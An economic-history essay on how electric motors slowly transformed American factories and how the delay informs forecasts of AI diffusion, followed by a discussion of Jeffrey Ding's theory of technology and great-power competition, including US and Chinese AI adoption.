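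The first electrified factories replaced the engine with a motor and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the weaving floor. Switching to a motor often saved small firms money, because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal, but it usually didn't for large factories with good engines. ETHW's *How They Won the Market* explains that where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs, so it had to do something that steam could not easily do.

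Group drive went further by giving each group of related machines its own motor and short shaft, so a manager could shut down one department while another worked overtime. By 1892 General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, or some 120 feet each. Factories that adopted group drive typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. They could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been hard to reach with belts and shafts. Power no longer had to pass through holes in the floors, where fire could spread, so many manufacturers paid lower insurance premiums.

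Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. In 1895 a speaker at an engineers' meeting called this "the extreme view", and it looked wasteful because it required more motor capacity than group drive, in which one motor ran several machines. Suppose ten machines each need five horsepower at full load but average only one. Their peak loads rarely coincide, so one ten-horsepower motor can probably drive the group, whereas ten separate motors would need a total of 50 horsepower. In practice, unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

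Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed between them. With no shafts and belts overhead, they could install travelling cranes, skylights and better lamps, and new buildings could have lighter roofs. Workers could carry portable tools to a large workpiece instead of dragging it to a machine. Belts no longer slipped, so machines ran at a steadier speed, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing floor area.

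Manufacturers at first bought motors to save coal, but power cost too little for the savings to matter much. Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

The larger gain was in output. Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor, reported in 1901 that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 percent more, or even more than that, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to install electric motors, and factories that gained nothing had less reason to report their results.

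Even a smaller gain in output would have been worth far more than the savings on coal. A hypothetical factory spends $100,000 a year, half of it on materials, to make 100,000 items. It spends at most $3,000 on fuel, so cutting that by a quarter saves at most $750, or less than a cent per item. If a better layout raises output by 25 percent with the same workers and machines, the factory spends $62,500 on materials and $50,000 on everything else to make 125,000 items. The cost per item falls from a dollar to 90 cents.

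### The surge of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for electric motors with his productivity indexes for American manufacturing, in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
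| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour grew 1.2 percent a year in the twenty years to 1919 (from 146.2 to 186.6) and 5.6 percent a year in the next ten (from 186.6 to 321.5). It would have taken almost 60 years to double at the earlier rate and about 13 at the later one.

Capital productivity changed even more sharply. Between 1899 and 1919 manufacturers more than tripled the capital they used, while their output only slightly more than doubled. During the 1920s they raised output by 64 percent with only 8 percent more capital and 5 percent fewer hours of work.

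The year 1919 is an awkward starting point because industry was still recovering from the war. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) avoids relying on single years by fitting trends to annual data. It still finds that productivity growth accelerated, from 1.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1 percent between 1919 and 1929.

Its link with unit drive is less certain, since nobody surveyed how many factories used each layout. Devine inferred that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War, based on engineers' debates, textbooks and machine designs. In 1926, a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

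### Paul David's explanation

The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David answered in a 1990 essay that electricity, too, had at first shown little effect on productivity. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* recounts from his essay that in 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power.

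David thought much of the delay came from old factories that were still worth running. Suppose an old mill makes cloth for 8 cents a yard in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric mill would do it for 6 cents, plus 3 cents for interest and depreciation on the building and machinery. The owner has already paid for the old mill, so the choice is between 8 cents and 9, and the old mill stays open. Once it wears out, any replacement will have capital costs too, and the electric mill becomes the cheaper choice. Replacing an old technology with a better one can therefore take decades, because the old buildings have to wear out first. Growing industries electrify sooner because they need new factories anyway, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plant.

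Manufacturers also had to learn how to use the motors. Early buyers saw electricity as a way to power the factory, and only later as a way to rearrange the work inside. Electricity companies found that customers needed help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its sales department, under Sarah Sheridan, sold a complete service and offered higher productivity as part of it. David and Wright add that companies had to change how they defined jobs and whom they hired, which takes longer than installing wiring.

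Factories also needed other inventions. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. The speed of alternating-current motors was hard to vary, so they suited factories better once specialised machines had become common. Factories also needed cheap current. In 1909 they generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, but in 1919 utilities with large steam turbines supplied 57 percent.

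David and Gavin Wright wrote in 2003 that, given the history of electricity, it was reasonable to say it was too early to be disappointed in computers. David never meant the comparison as a timetable. It does not show that a productivity surge must come, or that computers will spread along the same curve, because the outcome depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make. He and Wright suggested that the personal computer had taken offices in a less productive direction. People used it to make more attractive documents and presentations, but organised their work much as before.

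American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s but slowed again within about ten years. An economist who used the history of electricity to forecast the effect of computers would have predicted the surge but expected it to last longer.

### How much of the surge came from electricity?

Manufacturing output per hour rose by 72 percent in the 1920s, and the gains Crocker reported are too small to account for that. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If every newly electrified factory had produced 30 percent more per hour, manufacturing as a whole would have gained about 7.5 percent. If all electrified factories, old and new, had waited until the 1920s to switch to unit drive and then gained 30 percent, the overall gain would still have been only 23 percent. Power capacity is a rough measure of a factory's importance, and purpose-built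 plants may have gained more than Crocker's manufacturers did, but something besides motors must have contributed to the rise.

David and Wright point to the rising cost of labour. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this immigration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages relative to the general price level were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers who paid that much had good reason to reduce turnover, raise their hiring standards and reorganise the work. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, partly because Ford showed them openly to other manufacturers.

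If expensive labour pushed manufacturers to redesign their factories, part of the forty-year delay was due to when immigration stopped, and electricity might have raised productivity sooner in a country that was short of workers. David and Wright do not treat wages as a rival explanation, though. Industries that saved the most capital also tended to save the most labour, which one would not expect if firms were simply buying machines to replace expensive workers. Productivity growth also accelerated in 13 of 14 industrial groups, so the causes must have reached nearly all of manufacturing, as both electricity and high wages did.

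Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) estimates how much electricity contributed to growth across the whole American economy. It multiplies the growth rate of each type of capital by that capital's share of national income. Electric utilities' capital, for example, grew by 8.8 percent a year between 1899 and 1929 and earned roughly 2.4 percent of income, so it added 0.21 percentage points a year to growth. With electrical equipment and efficiency gains included, the total was 0.56 points a year, or 28 percent of the growth in output per person. For the 1920s alone, it was 0.98 points, or 47 percent.

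About 0.7 of those 0.98 points are a spillover, meaning a productivity gain beyond the return on the equipment. Crafts took that figure from an earlier comparison by David and Wright, in which productivity accelerated most in the industries that had adopted unit drive most widely. Without the spillover, electricity added only about 0.3 points a year even in the 1920s. Most of the measured effect therefore rests on one correlation across industries, and the firms that bought the most new motors may well have been the ones building new plants and assembly lines, which could also have raised productivity.

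Crafts also offers a simpler reason for the slow start. A new kind of equipment cannot add much to growth while it makes up a tiny part of the economy's capital, however well its owners use it. If 5 percent of factories gain 25 percent, manufacturing gains a little over 1 percent. The gain's small size is enough to explain why nobody noticed it in 1900, without any theory about how factories learned to use electricity. By his figures, computers added at least as much to growth in their early phase as electricity did in its own, and he thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more.

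*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared 108 British manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was 0.22, which means that differences in one accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences in the other. The paper also found that the productivity gain varied widely between countries. The British comparison covers just five years in the middle of a depression, so any gain from electricity would be hard to detect. If David is right that factories need years to learn how to use their motors, an industry that bought them in 1932 might have gained little by 1935.

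In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Such a technology should lead to further inventions in many other fields, so they studied citations to patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s. Electrical patents did not stand out from those in other fields, so Moser and Nicholas rejected the label. Petralia (2018), reviewing this and similar work, concludes that either no technology meets the theoretical standard or patents have so far been a poor way to measure it. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017), which examined patents from 1860 to 1930, found that electricity does meet the criteria.

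Patents can show where inventors got their ideas, but they miss improvements that can't be patented, such as a mill owner's better arrangement of looms. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) therefore looked at production. It found that electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy in the broad branches of Swedish industry that used electricity for several purposes. Because energy was a small part of costs, this is stronger evidence that electricity was widely useful than that it caused the great surge in output per worker.

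Despite these criticisms, the evidence still supports a delay, since motors were scarce in 1899 and productivity jumped after 1919. It is less certain that reorganised factories caused most of the jump. Anyone using this history to forecast AI is therefore relying on a forty-year delay that was partly the time people needed to learn a new technology and partly an accident of wars, wages and building cycles.

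### What slow adoption does to a lead

Slow adoption reduces the advantage of being first. Between 1909 and 1919, the electric share of American factory power rose by about 2.8 percentage points a year. A country that followed the same path two years later would have been five to six points behind. If electrification raised each factory's output by 25 percent, that country's industry would have produced about 1.4 percent less than the leader's from the same resources. If the whole change had taken four years, half of the later country's factories would still have had no electric motors when the leader finished.

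Slow adoption can also outlast patent protection. When Tesla's motor patents expired in 1905, motors still supplied less than a quarter of factory power, so other manufacturers could copy his basic design before most eventual customers had bought a motor.

David and Wright argue that a latecomer can adopt a mature technology quickly, without repeating the mistakes of the country that developed it. It may also have less old plant to protect. Many small Japanese weaving firms, for instance, went from hand looms to electric power looms without buying a steam engine.

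However, this argument concerns the lead gained by inventing first. A country that adopts the technology first may keep its lead much longer, because rivals cannot catch up just by reading published research. They must also build new factories, lay cables and train workers.

### AI in use

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI. They already had phones, computers and internet connections, so most could start within minutes for free.

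Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and between 9 and 10 percent two years later. When it broadened the question to cover any business function, at the end of 2025, the figure was a little under a fifth. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in November 2025 that 88 percent of the people it surveyed worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. The Census Bureau's sample includes many small firms, such as restaurants and builders, while McKinsey's leans towards large companies, which count as users even if only one department uses AI.

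Only about a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that their organisation had begun to expand AI across the business, and 39 percent saw any effect on its overall profit. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every procedure and job description has done roughly what the Taftville mill did with its basement motors.

These surveys are a year old, and spending on AI has risen quickly since. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew almost fivefold between February and the third quarter of 2026. Factory electrification was much slower. Crafts estimated that the stock of electrical equipment in American factories grew by about 15 percent a year from 1899 to 1929, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes more than eleven years. However, some of Anthropic's growth may have come at the expense of its competitors, and higher spending on AI does not prove higher productivity.

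People use AI most heavily in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double. The share later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were not obviously careless. Still, the target gave developers a reason to split one large change into two small ones, and a change that is never reversed can still be of little use.

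Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at what happened after the code was written. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the work behind each release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to (1 − s) + s/2.8 of what it was. If releases rise by 30 percent, this fraction equals 1/1.3, so s is about 36 percent. The remaining 64 percent would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases could rise by no more than about 56 percent unless the other steps also sped up. The exact share means little, because the calculation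 applies the "up to 180 percent" gain to everyone, but a factory has the same problem when it buys a faster lathe and parts pile up in front of the next machine.

The downloads are a separate problem. More releases are worth little if nobody wants the additional software, and reorganising the firm will not fix that.

### Must AI wait as long?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the economy over decades, at a speed that people and institutions set. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

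Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that discussions of AI tend to treat as one: the invention of new methods, their development into products, their adoption by people and firms, and their spread through the economy. Methods can improve very quickly without the other three speeding up as much. A model may pass a bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as a precedent.

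They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but outside researchers who checked it in use found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals, regulators and insurers have good reasons to try such systems out slowly, even when the models are cleverer.

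Narayanan and Kapoor also distrusted the early figures on AI's popularity. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Their point was fair at the time and may still apply to many jobs, but it is much weaker for programming, where AI now writes much of the code.

People who expect faster change reply that AI does not face the biggest obstacle to electrification. A manufacturer had to write off a working building to get the full benefit of unit drive. A firm that adopts AI pays a monthly bill and uses the computers it already owns, while developers and cloud companies pay for the expensive new infrastructure. When a better model comes out, the firm can switch thousands of employees to it in a day without replacing any equipment, whereas a factory with motors from 1905 had to buy new ones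 to benefit from later improvements.

AI can also do part of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to each customer, and good engineers were scarce. An AI agent can read a company's old programs, write the software that connects them, test it and draft instructions for the staff. If adoption is slow because too few people know how to redesign work, AI reduces that shortage as it spreads.

 

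The two sides mostly have different obstacles in mind. Cheap installation and help from AI itself address old equipment and scarce expertise, but they do much less to settle who can decide that a department no longer needs its weekly approvals, or who is responsible when an automated decision goes wrong. An AI model can draft an application to a drug regulator, but the trial still takes months because researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover.

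New companies can avoid some of this delay. Utilities found it easier to sell unit drive to firms building new factories than to firms that already had their own power plants. A new factory took years to build, but a few people can start a software or accounting firm in weeks and organise it around AI from the first day. Established firms may therefore have less time to adjust than the owners of steam-powered mills did.

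Earlier technologies also suggest that the wait is getting shorter. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The IMF (2025) cites his finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, but they do not support treating forty years as a fixed period. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) expects general-purpose technologies to transform economies gradually, but allows that AI could be a revolutionary exception.

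Forty years is therefore probably far too long an estimate for programming and much office work, and more plausible for hospitals, courts and building sites. The speed of the change affects how much a lead is worth. Suppose a country gains the full benefit of AI at a steady rate, and a rival follows the same path three months later, about the gap that Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models. The rival trails by 0.6 percent of the eventual benefit if the change takes forty years, and by 5 percent if it takes five.

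Both figures assume that the two countries adopt AI equally fast. If the leader takes five years to adopt it, and the rival starts three months later but takes only four years, the rival catches up fifteen months after the leader started and is ahead from then on.

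## Which countries gained, in wealth and in war

Countries with the same inventions can adopt them at very different speeds. The leading industrial powers built their first electrical systems within nine years of one another, but by 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Scott Alexander's claim that electricity left the balance of power unchanged therefore depends on whether the countries that used more electricity became richer or stronger than the rest.

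### Two theories of how countries rise

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding compares two theories of how countries rise. According to the older one, which political scientists call the leading-sector theory, a country rises by monopolising innovation in new industries. It invents a product, dominates the resulting industry and profits from exports until rivals learn to make the product themselves. The usual example is Germany, whose chemical companies led the world in the late nineteenth century.

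Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, even if somebody else invented it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen discuss the German example in their review of his book, part of *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In his reading, they explain, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States gained more because its companies applied basic chemical processes in many industries.

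The theories make different predictions about when a country should pull ahead, and why.

| | Monopolising new industries | Spreading a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early, before rivals can copy the product | Decades later, once many industries have adapted |
| Phase that matters | Invention and first production | Diffusion |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Many industries, including old ones |

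How widely a technology is used across the economy matters because new industries start small. Suppose a new industry makes up 3 percent of a country's economy, and a rival country, equal in everything else, produces twice as much in that industry with the same resources. The rival's total output is 3 percent higher. A technology that raised output by 10 percent in industries making up 60 percent of the economy would raise total output by 6 percent, which is twice that gain.

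Ding attributes differences in diffusion mainly to training. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to particular businesses, and a few brilliant inventors cannot replace them. In Britain during the first industrial revolution, mechanics learned at evening lectures. In the late twentieth century, American universities taught computer science to large numbers of students. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it was slower to use computers in the rest of its economy. *Engines of Power* calculates that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

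### Why America overtook Britain

Germany did not gain the most from electricity, even though it was a leading producer of electrical equipment. Siemens and AEG were among the strongest manufacturers in the world, and Ding reports that Germany had about half of the world's electrical exports before the First World War. Export figures understate the size of American manufacturers, which sold mostly to their own enormous market. But despite its success in selling electrical equipment, Germany used less electricity at home than the United States did.

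Britain was strong in electrical invention but slow to adopt electricity. Joseph Swan, Charles Parsons and Sebastian Ferranti all worked there, but local politics kept its power stations small. Around the time of the First World War, London had about fifty types of supply system at ten different frequencies, so an appliance bought in one district might not work in the next. Parliament did not create a board to build a national grid until 1926.

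By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per head was 23 percent below Britain's in 1870 and 8 percent above it in 1913. Electricity doesn't explain much of this overtaking, because American factories gained most from it in the 1920s. Ding credits machine tools, though retellings of his argument often credit electricity.

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, that cuts metal to an exact shape. Accurate machine tools let factories make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American gunmakers developed these methods before the Civil War, and makers of sewing machines, typewriters and bicycles adopted them afterwards. A mechanic who had learned to set up a milling machine in one of these industries could do it in another. Ding's theory predicts this pattern, though people usually cite a different technology.

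Electricity is a better candidate for explaining why the American lead over Britain grew after 1913. On Maddison's figures, the lead rose from 8 percent that year to 25 percent in 1929. Nicholas Crafts's highest estimate is that electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth in the 1920s. If Britain gained half as much each year, the gap would have widened by about 5 percent over ten years. This estimate is generous, because most of Crafts's figure is an uncertain spillover. Britain had also fought much longer in the First World War and suffered high unemployment through the 1920s.

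Alexander is therefore mostly right about rank. The United States was already the world's largest economy before electricity had much effect, and electricity moved no country from the second rank to the first. But he also doubts that electricity gave America any special advantage, and the evidence is against him on that point. An advantage of a few percent of national output every year is large, about as much as many countries spend on their armed forces.

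### What the reviewers dispute

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan's failure to overtake the United States has simpler causes than slow computerisation. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have needed much higher output per head to match America's total. Its governments also avoided economic reform. According to Kang, Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, to $6.2 trillion, and at 3 percent a year it would have reached about $11 trillion. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per head to match its total.

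Ding replies that size alone does not make a country powerful, because a poor country with a huge population must spend much of its output on feeding and policing its people. He favours a measure that combines total output with output per head. He writes that Japan, at its peak in the early 1990s, had 71 percent of America's total output and 85 percent of its output per head. China's total is now about 65 percent of America's, so he concludes that China has further to go than Japan did.

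Ding's two figures for Japan cannot come from the same set of prices. He says Japan had about half of America's population, so with 85 percent of America's output per head, its total output would have been only about 42 percent of America's. The higher figure probably uses market exchange rates, and the lower one adjusts for what money buys in each country.

China's score depends on how output is priced. Suppose power is total output multiplied by output per head, and the United States scores 1. At market exchange rates, China scores only about 0.1. Adjusted for price differences between countries, China's economy is about 30 percent larger than America's and its score is about 0.4, slightly above Japan's peak of about 0.36 on the same basis. Kang's point about population is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests.

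Wei and Solingen object that the theory can hardly fail if a historian looks for good training systems only in countries known to have adopted a technology widely. They want Ding to specify in advance which institutions work. He admits that he has not done so, and says the form of training has changed from one industrial revolution to the next while its function has stayed the same. His theory is easier to test on the past than to use to decide what kind of school a government should build.

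Daniel Drezner doubts that governments can use the theory. They would have to recognise a general-purpose technology before its effects appeared, then invest in it for decades, which few politicians have reason to do. He also thinks Ding leaves out politics, since a productivity boom creates losers who may resist it. Ding answers that governments can identify such technologies early by using patent data to count how many fields mention them. He accepts that the politics is difficult, because wide diffusion benefits many people a little, whereas support for a single industry has a few determined beneficiaries.

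Governments already treat AI as a general-purpose technology, so the difficulty of recognising one hardly matters here. The delay is a harder problem. If AI changes the ranking of countries through diffusion, the most important decisions may be about colleges and hospital rules, and the officials who make them will have left office before anyone can measure the results.

### Places that electricity reached late

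Most comparisons of this kind include only countries that became rich. According to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026), 655 million people in 2024 still had no electricity, 142 years after Pearl Street opened. They made up about 8 percent of the world's population, and more than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected* reports a higher count of 730 million from the International Energy Agency.

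The number of people without electricity in sub-Saharan Africa barely changed between 2010 and 2024, falling from 565 million to 563 million, according to Africa Sustainability Matters' *Sub-Saharan Africa now accounts for 86% of Global electricity access deficit*. *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, by SEforALL, an international organisation that promotes energy access, calculates that Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, but the population grew about as fast. Worldwide, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. SEforALL expects 644 million people still to be without it in 2030.

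Rural areas have fallen further behind towns. In sub-Saharan Africa, the number of rural people without electricity rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024. The total barely changed, so the number in towns must have fallen from about 189 million to 116 million. Some people without electricity live close to a power line, and the World Bank notes that many households cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring.

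The United States had the same problem on a smaller scale. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity from a power line, although most homes in towns did. Private companies saw little profit in running miles of wire to a single customer. The federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives, and within twenty years nearly all farms had a connection. Many African governments cannot borrow on terms like those the cooperatives received.

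Lack of electricity is a result of poverty as well as a cause. The economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered subsidised connections to randomly chosen groups of households in rural Kenya, and found little economic benefit over the next few years. Most of the families could not afford appliances that would earn them money. A connection is worth much more to a region with factories, roads and customers, so a region that falls behind in one of these tends to fall behind in the others.

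None of this refutes Alexander, who was writing about rivalry between great powers. But some countries can lose out on a technology even if no country wins. No country kept the others from building power stations, yet several generations in the poorest countries have lived without electric light, refrigeration or powered machinery. Open-weight AI models could spread just as unevenly, since anyone may download one but running it takes computers and reliable power.

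### How electricity changed armed forces

Some scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps between armies. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a weapon. Companies develop it for ordinary customers, so if military uses stay close to civilian ones, armed forces around the world may soon be able to buy it. Drezner has made a similar argument. But Horowitz also thought computing costs might put the best systems beyond all but the richest countries.

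In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, use the history of electricity to argue against this levelling effect. They find that electricity changed armed forces in many small ways, and that these changes took decades and depended on civilian industry.

Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. On the new battleships of the 1900s, electrical instruments measured the range to a target and passed orders to the gunners, so ships could fire their heavy guns accurately from much farther away. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s had predicted more dramatic uses, including electric shells and destructive rays, and in 1911 a magazine published a prediction that electric currents would have made guns obsolete by 1950.

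Radio shows how slowly this happened. The British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. The United States Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. Commanders, like the owners of steam-powered factories, could buy the equipment long before they were willing to reorganise around it.

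Armed forces also had to compete with private companies for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the United States Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian electrician with similar skills earned about $100. The army had chosen direct current for its coastal forts but gradually switched to alternating current because running a system separate from the civilian one cost too much.

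Electricity also helped countries make weapons. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Aircraft were made largely of aluminium, and smelting a tonne of it took roughly 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a country with big hydroelectric dams had an advantage in building them. Electricity was only part of the reason for the American lead, because the United States also had a larger population than either country and its factories were not bombed.

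### Britain and Russia

Ding and Dafoe test their argument by comparing Britain with Russia. If general-purpose technologies evened out military power between countries, Russia should have caught up easily. It was a great power with a large army and access to the same inventions. Its military tried hard to use them, sending officers abroad to study, training scientists and subsidising electrical firms. Its electrically fired naval mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to learn about them in 1877.

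These efforts produced a few skilled groups but no broad industry. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off the imports, Russian factories could not make replacements. British commanders, by contrast, could draw on a large civilian industry, and British signals intelligence employed some of the country's best electrical engineers.

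At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, German forces destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians were short of equipment and of people trained to encrypt messages, so they sent marching orders that the Germans could read.

Russia's general poverty or its conservative generals might explain all this without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which both navies adopted in the same years. A submarine has few uses outside war and needs a small group of specialists. Russia did much better with submarines. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and its best boats were as good as foreign ones. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank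 15 in total. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

The comparison is suggestive, but two countries and two technologies cannot establish a general rule. Russia's submarines were close to Britain's in quality, but Russia had only 18 modern submarines when the war began, while Britain had more than 70. Russian submarines also relied on German engines, and suffered when the war stopped deliveries. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg had other causes, including two Russian generals who failed to support each other and German railways that moved troops quickly between them.

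Russia had decades to buy or copy electrical equipment and still entered the war far behind, so levelling is not automatic. Ding and Dafoe expect the advantage to go to whichever armed forces can draw on a strong civilian industry. A challenger may have one, so the strongest military will not necessarily gain.

They also warned that forecasts of military AI were too hasty. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its full military effect would not be felt until around the 2050s. They wrote this in 2022 and acknowledged evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. The 2050s now looks late for intelligence analysis and hacking, where a government can use commercial models on existing computers. That date is more plausible for ships and aircraft, which take decades to design and replace.

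### Training and adoption in the United States and China

In his book, Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. China scores well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, which measure innovation. Ding puts more weight on the number of capable software engineers and on how widely companies already use computing, and he finds a persistent American lead in both. He thinks Washington worries too much about discoveries leaking to China. In his reply to the reviewers, he praises the workforce training in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, provided the government fully implements it. He also calls shutting out Chinese students self-destructive.

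American policy includes some support for training. In its 2025 action plan, the White House told the Treasury to clarify that employers can pay for many AI courses without their workers owing tax on the benefit. It also proposed places where companies could try AI under lighter rules. But the plan set no national target for adoption and left most decisions to businesses.

China's central government, the State Council, set targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The document calls for AI teaching at every level of education and for skills training to help people find new work, and it encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. Much of it reads like an application of Ding's theory, although it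 also calls for scientific breakthroughs.

Officials have since added plans for particular industries. One from October 2026 aims to have AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, along with 100 flagship AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The government has also set up more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can test AI before paying to install it. These bases do some of the work that Detroit Edison's sales engineers did for factory owners.

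China's reported figures for AI adoption are impressive but hard to interpret. On 1 December, the state news agency Xinhua cited the planning commission's figure that AI penetration in key industries had passed 80 percent, in *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Two days later, the state-run Global Times quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent, in *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Earlier in the year, China Innovation Watch (2026) reported that industrial penetration had risen from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year.

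These figures may be consistent, because "key industries" could include banks and telephone companies. But the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the government gave no guidance on how to measure penetration. Without a definition, local officials can easily report that they have met a target. The 2027 target is also for devices and agents, so a figure of 80 percent for "key industries" does not mean that China has met it early. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who reviewed Ding's book, asked what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure.

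Counts of individual users are clearer. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that just over half the population were users at the end of June. Six months earlier the total was 602 million, or 42.8 percent, which China Innovation Watch compared with 54.6 percent in the United States. The real gap was probably smaller, because the American figure matches a survey of adults aged 18 to 64, while the Chinese percentage includes children and the elderly. Among Chinese users, 76 percent were asking AI to answer questions, which is weak evidence of whether factories and offices have become more productive.

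### More than one race

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who works at the research organisation RAND, also argue that innovation alone will not decide the outcome. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they describe several contests between the United States and China: to build the best models, to use AI in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to use it throughout their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries rely on. They also warn that both countries should avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

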